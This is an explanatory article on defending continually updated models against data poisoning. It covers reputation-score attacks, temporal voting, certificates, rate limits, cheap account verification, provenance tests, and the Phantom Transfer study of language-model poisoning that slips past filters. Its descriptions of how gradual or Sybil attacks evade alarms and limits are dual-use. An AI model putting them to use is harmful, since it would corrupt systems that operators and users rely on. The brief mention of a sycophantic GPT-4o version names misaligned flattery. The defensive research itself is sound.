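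It is also unclear what the accounts could have changed. Fake views and likes might have raised a video's own popularity score for a few hours. If TikTok trained its recommender on them, they might also have changed the model's parameters and therefore which videos it recommended later. TikTok's parent company has built a system that can train on user actions within minutes, but there is no public evidence that the Romanian campaign altered a model this way.

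### Reputation scores that forget

Ratings of sellers, drivers and other participants also need to stay current, because people's behaviour changes. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a formula that uses a forgetting factor. Suppose the i-th of n ratings contains an amount rᵢ of praise and an amount sᵢ of criticism. The totals are

r = Σ rᵢλ^(n−i) and s = Σ sᵢλ^(n−i),

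and the estimated chance that the next transaction goes well is

(r + 1)/(r + s + 2).

The added 1 and 2 give a newcomer with no ratings a neutral score of 0.5. Without forgetting (λ = 1), seven good ratings and one bad one give a score of 0.8.

Forgetting gives people a reason to keep behaving well. Without it, a seller with 100 good ratings and no bad ones scores 0.99, and cheating five buyers in a row lowers this only to 0.94. With λ at 0.9, the weights of all past ratings add up to about 10, so a seller with a long perfect record scores 0.92, and five frauds in a row lower that to 0.58.

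But the seller can also recover quickly, with the score back above 0.85 after 16 honest sales. In an on-off attack, a participant exploits this by misbehaving while the score is high, then behaving well until the bad ratings fade. Every rating may be honest, since the attacker manipulates the score by choosing when to earn good and bad ones.

A seller could misbehave on expensive sales and then restore their score with cheap ones. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to ratings of more valuable transactions. If each rating of a cheap sale had a tenth of the normal weight, cheap sales would still make the old bad ratings fade, but the seller's score could not rise above 0.67 until they completed some larger sales honestly.

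Three men used a similar plan on eBay to try to sell a fake painting for $135,805. Two of them had first built up good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales. The buyer became suspicious and the sale fell through. At the time, eBay simply added up ratings, so this fraud did not depend on forgetting old ones. A seller can use a good reputation to commit one big fraud whether or not old ratings are forgotten, but forgetting makes it easier to repeat the fraud from the same account.

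### Forgetting good conduct faster than bad

One defence against the on-off attack uses two forgetting factors, so that bad conduct counts for longer than good. *A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks* (Kang and Wu, 2014) applies this to networks in which viewers pass pieces of video to one another and a malicious participant can send corrupted ones. Under the formula above without forgetting, someone who sends one corrupted piece after every two clean ones keeps a score above 0.5, and other viewers may go on trusting them.

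Suppose each new rating of the seller multiplies the weight of old praise by 0.9, as before, but the weight of old criticism by a second factor, 0.98.

| | Both factors 0.9 | Praise 0.9, criticism 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Score after five frauds | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Honest sales needed to return to 0.85 | 16 | 81 |
| Share of sales a seller can spoil and still average about 0.85 | 8% | 1.8% |

The seller can now cheat less than a quarter as often, but accidents also count for longer. An honest seller whose parcels go astray 2 percent of the time would settle at a score of about 0.84, just below a cut-off of 0.85. With equal factors, the same seller would score 0.90. Chae, DiPippo and Sun (2015), in *Trust management for defending on-off attacks*, try to reduce this problem with a scheme that distinguishes temporary errors from disguised misbehaviour. They tested it in simulations of wireless sensors.

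Kang and Wu also change the score itself. Let c be the number of clean pieces received from a participant and p the number of corrupted ones. The score is

e^(−ρp) × c/(c + η),

where ρ and η are positive constants. Each corrupted piece multiplies the score by e^(−ρ), however many clean pieces came before. With ρ at 0.7, a single corrupted piece halves the score, and no amount of good behaviour can raise it above one half until the corrupted piece begins to fade from the record.

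Forgetting bad conduct slowly protects against dishonest participants but makes honest ones more vulnerable to dishonest raters. If a rival posts five false complaints about an honest seller, the seller's score falls as it would after five real frauds, and the seller needs 81 good sales instead of 16 to return to 0.85. In the streaming network, viewers can partly protect themselves by relying more on their own experience with a participant as it accumulates, but a shopper who has never bought from a seller has only other people's ratings to go on.

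### Review bombing on Steam

In a review bombing, many people post negative reviews of a product within a few days, often over something other than its quality. In a well-known case from September 2017, the developer of the game *Firewatch* filed a copyright claim against PewDiePie, a popular YouTuber who had used a racist slur in a live broadcast. His supporters responded by posting many negative reviews of the game on Steam, Valve's online games shop.

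Steam shows one score for all of a game's reviews and another for those from the last 30 days. Suppose a game has 10,000 reviews, including 300 from the last 30 days, and both scores are 90 percent positive. If 1,000 negative reviews then arrive within a few days, the overall score falls to 82 percent and the recent score falls to 21 percent. A month later, the campaign no longer affects the recent score, but the overall score recovers only as new positive reviews arrive.

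Valve responded later that month by adding a chart of positive and negative reviews over time to each game's page, so that shoppers could see a sudden spike and look into its cause. The scores still included reviews from the spike. In March 2019 Valve announced that it would use software to detect unusual review activity, which staff would then investigate. If they judged that a campaign was off-topic, they would leave all reviews from that period out of the score. The reviews would stay on the page, and users could choose to see a score that included them.

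Steam's reviewers need to have the game in their accounts, so most people in such a campaign are probably real customers, not bots. Checks for fake accounts would therefore be of little use. Volume alone cannot identify a campaign either, since a game that breaks after an update also gets a burst of bad reviews, so Valve's staff have to decide which complaints are relevant. The company chose to treat objections to digital rights management, the software that restricts copying, as off-topic, although it acknowledged that some players care about the issue. Its rule also removes the ratings of people who reviewed the game honestly during the same days.

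## Defences that spread influence over time

An operator can limit in advance how much the data from any one period counts, so that a burst of poisoned data does little harm even if nobody notices it. Valve, by contrast, can remove a wave of reviews from a game's score only after its software and staff have noticed it. Limits set in advance slow the system's response to real changes, because a new scam or fashion also begins as a burst of unusual data.

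### Earliness and duration

Most guarantees against poisoning assume a limit on how much data the attacker controls. Wang and Feizi (2023) instead assume a limit on the attacker's time, which they measure by the attack's earliness and duration. Earliness is how long before the end of data collection the attack began, and duration is how long it lasted. If a shop stops collecting reviews at the end of June, and an attacker posted fake ones from the start of April to the end of April, the earliness is three months and the duration is one month.

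Time is often scarcer than data for an attacker. A bot operator can send 10,000 messages almost as easily as 100, but moderators may ban the accounts within days. Some attackers also have no reason to start early. For example, an attacker who wants to smear a political candidate has no target until the candidate announces a campaign.

Wang and Feizi assume that attackers cannot forge timestamps. This is reasonable if the operator's own servers record when each data point arrives, but it fails if the operator trusts the date printed on a web page. It also fails if a developer downloads an old list of web addresses again, because an attacker who has bought some of the expired domains can then put new pictures into many past periods at once.

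### One vote per period

Wang and Feizi's defence, temporal aggregation, divides time into equal periods, such as months. At the end of each period, the operator trains a new model on the data from the last n periods and keeps the older models. To answer a query, the operator runs it through the latest k models and returns the most common answer.

Two guarantees follow from counting the models whose training data could include poison:

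- An attack that began within the last τ periods reaches at most τ votes, because every older model finished training before the attack started.
- An attack that lasted τ periods reaches at most τ + n − 1 votes, whenever it took place.

The second count is larger because training windows overlap. The first model the attack can reach finishes at the end of the attack's first period. The last has a training window that opens in the attack's final period, and it finishes n − 1 periods later. The attack can therefore reach τ + n − 1 models.

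Each vote that changes sides reduces the winning answer's lead by two, so the answer is safe if its lead is more than twice the number of votes the attack can reach.

Suppose nine models vote 7–2 that a message is fraudulent. With n = 1, a two-period burst can change at most two votes, so the models would still judge the message fraudulent, by 5–4 at worst. A three-period burst could reverse the result to 4–5. With n = 2, a two-period burst reaches three votes and could also reverse the result.

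| Clean vote (k = 9) | Most recent periods that can all be poisoned safely | Longest safe burst, n = 1 | Longest safe burst, n = 2 | Longest safe burst, n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 4 | 4 periods | 3 periods | 2 periods |
| 8–1 | 3 | 3 periods | 2 periods | 1 period |
| 7–2 | 2 | 2 periods | 1 period | None |
| 6–3 | 1 | 1 period | None | None |
| 5–4 | 0 | None | None | None |

Neither guarantee depends on the amount of poison. If a single model were trained on nine equal periods of data, an attacker who added ten times the usual volume to one period would control about 53 percent of the training data. Under temporal aggregation with n = 1, the same attack would affect one of nine votes.

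The guarantees require every model to start from clean parameters. If the operator saves money by fine-tuning each month's model from the previous one, the poison can pass to later models through the parameters, and the vote count no longer limits its influence.

Older voting defences divide the training data into parts without regard to time and train one model on each. A burst of 500 poisoned points would then probably land in all nine parts, so every model that votes would have trained on some of them. Dividing the data by time confines a burst but does little against a slow attack, in which the attacker can place a few points in every period.

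Voting defences need no analysis of how a model learns, so they work with large networks. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), which instead computes bounds on the training process, acknowledges that voting methods scale to larger models than its own method does. Voting defences may also resist more poisoning than they guarantee. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) reports that earlier tests found two of the older ones fairly effective against real attacks, for reasons that have little to do with the vote-counting argument behind their guarantees.

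### The price of waiting for a majority

A genuine change, like an attack, alters the result of the vote only after most of the models have learned from it. With k = 9 and n = 1, it takes five periods for five of the nine models to learn from a new kind of scam. If each period is a month, the filter gives the old answer until the end of the fifth month.

The vote treats long attacks much like genuine changes. Suppose all nine models normally agree, and every model trained on poisoned data gives the attacker's answer. An attack lasting up to four periods then has no effect. An attack lasting five periods changes the answer when the fifth poisoned model joins the vote, and the answer stays wrong until the first poisoned model drops out, five updates later. Longer attacks also make the answer wrong for as many updates as the attack lasted, starting four updates after the first poisoned model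 joins.

An operator who used only the newest of these models would be exposed to every one-period burst but would recover at the next update. Voting blocks short attacks completely but does not shorten long ones. A patient attacker therefore keeps poisoning the data until a majority of the votes are corrupted, which requires accounts that survive for several periods and enough poison in each period to corrupt that period's model separately.

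Shorter periods reduce the delay, but they also reduce how long an attacker must keep poisoning the data. With daily updates, the vote can detect a new scam after five days, but an attacker whose accounts last that long can control the vote. Shorter periods leave each model with less data to learn from.

Wang and Feizi built a benchmark from 191,939 news headlines published over 71 months. It simulates an operator who keeps collecting data and regularly deploys an updated model. The defence can be tested without an actual attack, because the margin of each vote shows how long an attack the answer would withstand. The certified fraction for a given earliness or duration is the share of test headlines that the system classifies correctly and by a sufficient margin.

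With one-month periods and n = 1, each voter trains on an average of only about 2,700 headlines, or 1.4 percent of the benchmark. Raising n to 3 triples the data per voter. It shortens the guaranteed duration by two periods but leaves the earliness guarantee unchanged, provided the votes are equally decisive. An operator who mainly fears last-minute attacks can therefore use longer training windows than one who fears a burst at any time.

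Storing and running k models takes about k times as much memory and computation as using one, although each update trains only one new model. Voting also suits fixed choices, such as fraud or not fraud, better than free text, where nine chatbots may give nine different replies. A company that trains a chatbot on user ratings could instead keep nine reward models and use their median score. With n = 1, that median would stay between the lowest and highest clean scores despite a burst lasting up to four periods.

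### Bounds against an attacker who watches the model

Wang and Feizi's attacker alters a stored dataset all at once. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone poisoning a continually updated model can instead observe each update and adjust the next attack. Under temporal aggregation, adjusting does not help the attacker affect more votes, as long as the honest data stays the same. In a recommender, the honest data may change, because a poisoned list of recommendations can alter what honest users click on.

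Bose and colleagues prove limits on the harm any such attacker can do. They assume that each arriving point has the same probability ε of being poisoned. The attacker sees every version of the model and may choose any point from an allowed set, such as all points within a fixed distance of the true average. The attacker wants to maximise the model's average error over a very long time.

The proof uses a function V, which assigns a number to every possible state θ of the model. For any choice of V,

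long-run average error ≤ maximum of [error at θ + expected next value of V − current value of V],

where the maximum covers every model state and every allowed poisoned point. Over a long enough time, V rises as much as it falls, so its changes average zero. The average of the bracket is therefore just the average error, and an average cannot exceed a maximum. Every V gives a valid limit, which the authors call a certificate, and the difficulty is to find a V that gives a low one.

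A running average shows how this works. Let the true value be 0, let the error be the estimate θ itself, and let η be the learning rate. If the attacker's point is z, the next estimate is on average (1 − η)θ + ηεz. Choosing V = θ/η turns the bracket into

θ + (1 − η)θ/η + εz − θ/η = εz.

The estimate's long-run average therefore cannot exceed ε times the largest allowed z. If 5 percent of the data is poisoned and points are at most one unit from the truth, the limit is 0.05, however the attacker reacts. The learning rate cancels out, as it did in Kloft and Laskov's result for mixed traffic.

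The certificate has the same gap as that result because both assume a constant ε, which a burst violates. If an attacker sends 500 poisoned points together in every 10,000, their weight still averages 5 percent, but with a forgetting factor of 0.999 it reaches 39 percent at the end of each burst.

### Choosing settings with a certificate

Bose and colleagues also use the certificates to design the learning rule. They choose the settings that minimise

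error on clean data + κ × certificate,

where κ sets how much clean performance the operator will give up for protection. They tune the settings on several related datasets, since the operator of a live system cannot know the future data in advance.

Their classifier is linear, and its main defence is regularisation, a penalty on large parameters. In each step, the penalty multiplies the parameters by a forgetting factor of 1 − ση, where σ is the penalty's strength and η is the learning rate. Across the settings they tested, the corresponding memory ranged from about 3,300 points to nearly 7 million. A stronger penalty also caps the size of the parameters, which limits how far any sequence of points can push them.

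They computed certificates for poisoning rates of 1 to 5 percent on three sets of images. For handwritten digits, they tuned the settings on pairs such as 4 and 9, then tested them on 1 and 7. Three kinds of simulated attack always did less damage than the certified limit. This is a useful check on the mathematics, but a stronger attack might come closer to the limit.

The test closest to a chatbot used HelpSteer, a public dataset of answers that people have rated for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. A pretrained language model, BERT, converted each prompt and answer into numbers, which the researchers reduced to 30 features. A linear reward model then learned to predict the ratings one at a time. According to both the certificates and the simulated attacks, the reward model was vulnerable with poorly chosen settings. Settings with lower certificates made it more robust.

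ServiceNow, where one of the researchers works, says in its summary, *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning*, that the framework can protect reward models in reinforcement learning. The HelpSteer test supports this only for a linear model on top of a fixed network. Developers of commercial reward models usually train the whole network, and the paper leaves deep learning to future work.

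Bose and colleagues also report that, in a test that estimated averages in 20 dimensions, error was much lower when the defence added random noise to every update. This is puzzling because noise that averages zero cannot reduce the shift caused by an attacker who always pushes in the same direction. The noise may have helped because the simulated attacker kept changing direction in response to the estimate.

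### Holding data back

A simpler defence is to wait before training on new data. During the wait, moderators can close fake accounts, users can report stolen ones, and the operator can drop anything that its author has deleted. In the fake-trend attacks on Twitter, the posts usually disappeared within ten minutes. A fifteen-minute hold that excluded deleted posts would have removed most of them, until the attackers started leaving them up for longer.

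A hold on new data stops only the attacks that somebody detects in time. Undetected poisoned data still enters the model later, at full weight. A patient attacker can avoid detection by sending data that looks harmless on inspection, or by using old accounts that behave normally until the attack.

The delay equals the length of the hold, which can be a serious drawback for a model that adapts quickly. The mail filter receives 100,000 messages a day, so with λ = 0.999 its data is on average about 14 minutes old. A 24-hour hold makes that average age more than a hundred times greater.

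If the operator can accept data that is a day old on average, raising λ to 0.99999 is an alternative to holding messages for review. The average age is then about 100,000 messages, or one day's traffic. A 500-message burst has a weight of 0.5 percent instead of 39 percent, even if nobody detects it. For a day-long hold to reduce the burst's average initial weight by as much, reviewers would have to catch about 99 percent of bursts.

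The comparison between longer memory and holds is less one-sided if the total effect matters more than the peak. As calculated earlier, a longer memory spreads a point's influence over more time without reducing the total, but a review that catches the burst during a hold removes all of its influence. Holds therefore make most sense where review is reliable and the model never updated quickly, as with Wikipedia's twice-monthly snapshots.

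### Comparing a fast model with a slow one

An operator can run two versions of a model on the same data, one with a short memory and one with a long memory, and raise an alarm when their outputs differ. The short-memory version serves users until an alarm is raised, so the defence adds no delay before then.

Suppose the mail filter keeps two estimates of the fraud rate, a fast one with λ = 0.999 and a slow one with λ = 0.99999. The true rate is 2 percent. The fast estimate varies randomly with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, so the operator sets the alarm to sound when the two estimates differ by 1.6 points, roughly five standard deviations. If an attacker sends 500 messages and reports them all as fraud, the alarm sounds after about 17.

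An attacker can raise the share of poisoned messages slowly enough for the slow model to keep up. For a steady rise, the gap between the two estimates equals the rise per message multiplied by the difference between the average ages of their data, which is 99,000 messages. To keep the gap below 1.6 points, the attacker can raise the estimate by only 0.000016 points per message. Reaching the burst's 41 percent would take about 2.4 million messages, nearly 500,000 of them from the attacker.

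The alarm raises the number of messages the attack needs from 500 to 500,000, and the time from a few minutes to about three weeks. Random variation would make the attack harder still, because an attacker just below the threshold would sometimes cross it. In the final stage, the attacker must send 40 percent of all incoming mail, which an operator could notice from the volume alone. A shift of only two or three points would be much easier to hide.

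If the operator responds to an alarm by switching to the slow model, the model also adapts more slowly to real scams. A real scam that raises the fraud rate to 40 percent would trigger the switch, and the slow estimate would then need nearly 17 hours to move halfway to the new rate, compared with ten minutes for the fast one. Someone has to judge whether an alarm reflects an attack or a real scam, which is hardest in the first minutes, when the counts may be identical.

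Attackers can also exploit the alarms. A spammer could send a crude burst of spam to trigger the switch to slower learning, then start a new scam before the filter switches back.

Comparing a fast and a slow neural network is less exact, since the two can differ for harmless reasons. The operator would have to compare their answers on a set of test questions, and a backdoor would show up only if one of the questions contained the trigger. Hu and Duan's check on consecutive tasks doesn't require a slow model, but it can detect a long run of poisoned tasks only where the run begins and ends.

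### Rolling back

If an attack succeeds, the operator can restore a copy of the model saved before the attack began. OpenAI did something similar when it withdrew its sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Restoring an older copy also discards everything the model learned from honest data after that copy was saved. The operator can recover this learning only if the data was stored and the model can be retrained on it without the suspicious part.

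The loss depends on how long the attack went unnoticed. A system that updates every five hours makes 14 updates in three days, and the operator would have to repeat or abandon all of them. ByteDance's Monolith keeps its training examples, which should make it possible to repeat the updates. With temporal aggregation and n = 1, the operator can ignore the votes from the poisoned periods without retraining.

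Rollback works when an attack's effects become visible and the operator can establish when the attack began. Establishing the start date is harder than seeing the effects, especially with attacks like Pang and colleagues', which weaken the model long before its accuracy falls.

A patient attacker can also continue for longer than the operator keeps saved copies. If the operator keeps them for 30 days, an attack that began 40 days ago has affected all of them. To recover from attacks up to six months old, the operator needs at least one copy older than that. Occasional copies, such as one a month, are enough, and they take up little space compared with the training data.

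Even a perfect rollback cannot undo decisions the model has already influenced.

### Using history to expose coordinated attacks

An operator who can link updates to the participants who sent them can also look at what each participant has contributed over time. This idea comes from federated learning, where many devices, or workers, send parameter updates to a central server. Researchers call workers that may send anything "Byzantine".

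Many servers defend against poisoning by replacing the average of the updates with something like a median, which ignores extreme values. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, explain why this is not enough. Honest updates vary at random because each worker uses a small sample of data. A malicious worker can send updates that lie well within this variation but always lean in the same direction, so the errors accumulate even though no single round looks suspicious.

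They prove that the problem affects every rule that ignores history. Suppose someone shuffled the workers' names before each round. A rule that looks only at the current round would give the same result, so it cannot distinguish five workers who lean the same way every time from honest workers who do so by chance. For any such rule, some learning problem leaves an error of at least the order of

δσ²/μ,

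however long training lasts. Here δ is the fraction of malicious workers, σ² is the variance of the honest updates, and μ measures how steeply the error rises away from the best model.

Their remedy is for each worker to send a running average of its updates, known as momentum:

new momentum = β × old momentum + (1 − β) × new update.

This is the formula for a forgetting factor, with β in place of λ. Averaging over time mostly cancels random variation but preserves a consistent push. With β at 0.99, the standard deviation of an honest worker's average falls to about 7 percent of the original. A push of half the original standard deviation, invisible in any one round, eventually stands out because it is seven times the new standard deviation.

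The server then combines these averages by centred clipping. It takes the difference between each worker's average and the previous round's result, shortens any difference longer than a limit r to length r, and adds the mean of these differences to the previous result. With N workers, no single worker can move the result by more than r/N in one step.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 images with 25 workers, five of them malicious (11 in one of the attacks). Momentum generally improved every combining rule they tried. Centred clipping did best in almost all the tests, and it performed very close to training with no attackers against the two attacks designed to accumulate over time.

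They also found that median-like rules can fail without any attack. When each digit in a training set was half as common as the one before, models trained with several of these rules learned only the two most common digits and reached 75 percent accuracy, while centred clipping was unaffected. This matters for drift because a new kind of honest behaviour usually starts among a minority of users, and a median would discard it.

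Momentum also makes workers slower to report real changes. With β at 0.99, the updates in a worker's average have a mean age of 99 rounds. A patient attacker can make smaller changes over more rounds, or exploit what the server stores from earlier rounds. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack that uses the previous round's result to get past centred clipping, and then proposes a stronger defence. Later work still builds on momentum, including *DP-BREM* (2025), which combines it with privacy protection.

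Real users also differ from one another far more than the workers in these experiments. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, note that most such defences assume all workers have identical data, and design new attacks for cases where the data differ. A user with unusual tastes leans consistently in one direction, as an attacker does, and averaging over time makes both stand out.

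The method also requires the same workers to be malicious throughout training. If a different group can be malicious in each round, past updates don't help identify the malicious workers, and the 2020 paper shows that no algorithm is then guaranteed to reach the best model. An attacker with enough Sybil accounts can do this by using each account once. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, perhaps with some form of identification. That is practical for a group of hospitals training a shared model, but much harder for a chatbot that anyone can rate.

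## Provenance checks and limits on contributors

A service that cannot check who its users are can still limit how much it learns from each account. Such a rate limit does not stop a burst of poisoned data, but the attacker then needs either more accounts or more time. If the operator uses at most c items per account per day, an attacker who wants to add k items must satisfy

accounts × days × c ≥ k.

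If the mail filter learns from at most five messages per account per day, an attacker needs 100 accounts to get the earlier burst of 500 poisoned messages into training in one day. A single account would need 100 days, and ten accounts would need ten.

These options differ greatly when the model has a short memory. With a forgetting factor of 0.999, one account sending five messages a day reaches only 0.5 percent of the weight, and the filter's other mail removes nearly all of that within an hour. Ten accounts sending at the same rate reach about 5 percent each day, and 100 acting together still reach 39 percent.

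A patient attacker gains much more influence on a page that receives few reviews. If a shop page receives ten honest reviews a day and one account adds five more each day, that account supplies a third of the data. After 100 days it holds about 26 percent of the weight, so a page like this needs a much lower limit, such as one review per account.

If the daily limit resets at midnight, each account can send five messages just before midnight and five just after, so 50 accounts are enough for the burst. The operator can prevent this by counting messages over the previous 24 hours.

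### What a hundred accounts cost

Many sites text a code to a new user's phone to check that a real person is registering. Vendors get around this check with large banks of SIM cards and sell the verifications openly. A University of Cambridge team tracks their prices on more than 500 platforms. According to the university's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025), a verification cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain, $0.08 in Russia and $4.93 in Japan over the year to July 2025.

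| Daily limit per account | Accounts for a 500-message burst in one day | Cost at the US price | Cost at the Japanese price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | $2.60 | $49 |
| 5 | 100 | $26 | $493 |
| 1 | 500 | $130 | $2,465 |

Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). Tightening the limit does little to change that, because an operator cannot set it below one message per account per day without ignoring some users altogether.

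Vendors keep millions of American and British verifications in stock, so supply is unlikely to be an obstacle either. Prices vary by platform, from about $0.10 for X and Instagram to $1.02 for WhatsApp. At 10 cents each, new verifications for the roughly 213,000 bots Elmas traced on Twitter would cost about $21,000.

An attack costs more than these prices, which cover only the text-message check. The attacker also needs software and internet addresses that do not reveal the accounts as fake. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21 percent of the time and another's more than 90 percent. At the 21 percent success rate, an attacker who paid the average US price for every attempt, including failures, would still spend only about $124 on 100 accounts.

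Japanese phone numbers for registering accounts are expensive because of the cost of SIM cards and rules on photo ID. That price protects a service only if the service requires Japanese numbers, because an attacker can otherwise register with a number from a cheaper country. X now shows each account's country of origin, but the University of Cambridge researchers point out that many vendors sell ways around such labels.

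### Limits on groups and shares

A limit per account forces the attacker to coordinate many accounts, which may leave traces. The accounts might share a device, a payment card or a block of phone numbers, and they might all act on the same subject within minutes. An operator who notices this can apply one limit to the whole group. If the attacker's 100 accounts fall into four linked groups, each limited to five messages a day, they can contribute 20 messages a day in total. Their weight then peaks at about 2 percent instead of 39 percent.

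Deciding which accounts belong together is difficult. Vendors route their traffic through mobile networks, where it mixes with ordinary customers' traffic. A rule that links too few accounts lets the attacker through, while one that links too many might treat everyone in a student residence as one person.

An operator can also cap contributions as a share of each update, but this works badly for single accounts. With a 1% cap, one account could send 1,000 of the 100,000 messages in a nightly batch, which is enough to deliver the whole 500-message burst. If an update contains only ten daily reviews, the same cap allows less than one review per account, so nobody could post.

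A share limit makes more sense for a whole class of accounts. Suppose all accounts less than a month old can together supply at most 50 of any 1,000 consecutive messages. The operator then no longer has to work out which new accounts belong to the same party. With a forgetting factor of 0.999, the attacker's messages carry less than about 8 percent of the total weight, even if the attacker sends the full allowance in bursts. As with Kloft and Laskov's limit on an attacker's share of traffic, the protection depends on enforcing the rule over short periods. A limit of 5 percent of a day's mail would allow 5,000 messages, and the attacker could send them all in a row.

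The class limit does not affect old accounts like those behind many of Turkey's fake trends, and small vendors resell such accounts. An operator could limit old accounts that suddenly become active, but this would also limit genuine users who return after long absences.

### Who loses influence under a limit

Suppose a parcel scam targets a small community of Portuguese speakers, most of whom opened their mail accounts that month, and forty of them report it on the same morning. If each account can contribute at most five messages, they can give the filter up to 200 examples. If the operator treats their accounts as one because they share a mobile network, they can contribute only five, and other members may lose money before the filter learns to catch the scam.

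An attacker can keep out more honest messages by using up the allowance for new accounts. Suppose new accounts may contribute 5,000 messages a day in total. If honest newcomers send 2,000, an attacker sends 18,000, and the operator picks 5,000 of them at random, only about 500 honest messages get through. The attack excludes about three-quarters of the honest messages even if the attacker's own messages have no effect on the model.

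Stricter identity checks would reduce the number of fake accounts but cause some inconvenience for everyone else. The experts interviewed for Ofcom's *Fraudulent advertising and account integrity expert insights on best practice* say that account verification can greatly reduce unauthorised access but may add friction for legitimate users. They do not measure this friction, and measurements of how much contributor limits harm minorities with urgent news are hard to find. If a minority community is small, the harm will not show up in an overall accuracy score.

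An operator can soften the limits by sending excess reports to a reviewer instead of discarding them. One person who reads Portuguese could examine 40 similar reports in a few minutes. But an attacker can flood the review queue too, so the operator needs a way to choose which reports to review first.

### Testing one source at a time

Limits apply equally to all accounts of the same kind. To distinguish between sources, an operator needs provenance, a record of who or what produced a piece of data, when, and through which channel. For a chatbot rating, this might include the account, the app, the version of the model that wrote the answer, and the arrival time recorded by the company's own server.

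Stokes and England (2021), in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, propose using cryptography to protect provenance records, the training software and the finished model. This can reveal whether anyone has altered the data since its source signed it, but not whether the source was honest, because a dishonest source can sign false data.

*Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes an early way to use provenance to find dishonest sources. The operator groups the data by source, such as a sensor or a user account. For each group, the operator trains one model with that group's data and one without it, then compares them on trusted examples. If the model does better without the group, the operator removes it before testing the next.

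Testing all the data from one source together makes poisoning easier to detect than testing each data point separately, because a single point may have too little effect to notice. It also takes less computation, since the operator retrains the model for each source instead of each point.

When no trusted examples exist, the operator can split all the data into a training half and a test half. The operator must then remove the suspected contributor's data from both halves, or that contributor can influence the test. In one simulation, removing a poisoned source from the training data alone seemed to reduce accuracy from 82 to 78 percent, because the poisoned test examples raised the poisoned model's score. Removing it from the test data as well raised accuracy to 93 percent, which exposed the source as harmful.

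The main experiments simulated a system of data-gathering devices and used trusted examples. Compromised devices sent only poisoned data, and the others sent none. The model chose between two classes, so random guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

| Data points per device | Devices compromised | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, source test | Accuracy, all poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
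| 10 | 10% | 68.4% | 80.2% | 87.3% |
| 10 | 40% | 50.0% | 67.2% | 85.3% |
| 50 | 10% | 85.8% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 50 | 20% | 62.1% | 72.8% | 93.0% |
| 50 | 40% | 50.0% | 73.8% | 92.7% |

The test usually helped, but it made the model slightly worse when 10 percent of devices were compromised and each supplied 50 points. This is probably because wrongly removing an honest device throws away 50 good examples. In a related experiment with 1,000 training points, the test needed at least 120 trusted examples to do better than no defence and about 280 to come close to removing all the poison.

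Baracaldo and colleagues assume that sources act independently and leave collusion to future work. An attacker can exploit this assumption with Sybil accounts. If 100 accounts each add five fraud reports to a batch of 100,000 honest messages with a true fraud rate of 2 percent, the estimate rises to about 2.5 percent. Removing any one account lowers it by only 0.005 percentage points, far too little to detect. The operator would have to remove all 100 together to see the effect, which requires already knowing that they are linked.

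Drift causes a different error, because the trusted examples describe the past, at least until someone checks newer ones. If the Portuguese speakers are the first to report a new scam, a model that learns from them may do worse on last month's trusted mail, where similar messages were genuine. The test would then remove the only contributors with accurate information about the scam.

### Official guidance

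In May 2025, the NSA, CISA, the FBI and security agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain published *AI Data Security*, which advises organisations to keep a signed record of where data came from and how it changed, in a database that permits additions but not silent edits. It also advises them to handle user feedback as securely as training data and to check the system again whenever new feedback enters the model. For a model that updates every five hours, this would mean several checks a day.

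For text and pictures from the open web, the agencies recommend relying on agreement between sites. For example, a developer might use a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This makes an attack harder in the same way as a limit per account, and it has the same weakness, since one party can run many websites. It also delays the use of real news, which usually appears on one site first.

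The agencies suggest, as a rule of thumb, that gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt change is more likely to be poisoning. This may be a reasonable way to decide what to investigate first, but it would be dangerous as an automatic filter, because the boiling frog attack is deliberately gradual and a genuine new scam can multiply the number of fraudulent messages overnight.

Europe also has a formal standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which applies to deployed systems, including generative AI. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. Its 13 principles include tracking and protecting assets, securing the supply chain, documenting data and monitoring a system's behaviour. These are sensible foundations for a provenance system, but an operator with a complete record still has to decide which sources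 to believe.

### Poison that looks like ordinary text

Operators cannot always rely on inspecting the data instead of judging its sources. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) show in *Phantom Transfer* that inspection can fail even when the operator knows how the attack works. They had a language model write short answers to ordinary questions while favouring a particular subject, such as the United Kingdom, and then discarded every answer that their filters linked to the subject. Other models trained on the remaining answers still developed a preference for that subject.

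Eleven defences that work on the data alone were tested. In the main comparison, no filter caught more than 6 percent of the poisoned examples, about the same share as such filters wrongly flagged in clean data, although both types of filter had caught every example of a conventional backdoor attack.

The strongest defences had unrealistic advantages. One filtered the data with a language model that was given a full description of the attack and its target, and another had a model rewrite every answer. After training on the poisoned data, GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom as its favourite in 50 percent of tests when a tenth of the examples had been removed at random, 56 percent after the informed filter, and 44 percent after rewriting. Rewriting reduced the effect considerably in some other cases. A classifier trained on examples of the actual poison stopped the attack for one of four subjects.

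In Phantom Transfer, the number of poisoned examples mattered less than their share of the training data. A set of 5,000 examples with 2,000 poisoned ones worked about as well as a set of 10,000 with 4,000. For simple backdoors, Souly and colleagues found that the number mattered more. A limit on each source's share should therefore help against an attack like Phantom Transfer, but a backdoor also calls for a limit on the number of examples. Operators rarely know in advance which kind of attack to expect.

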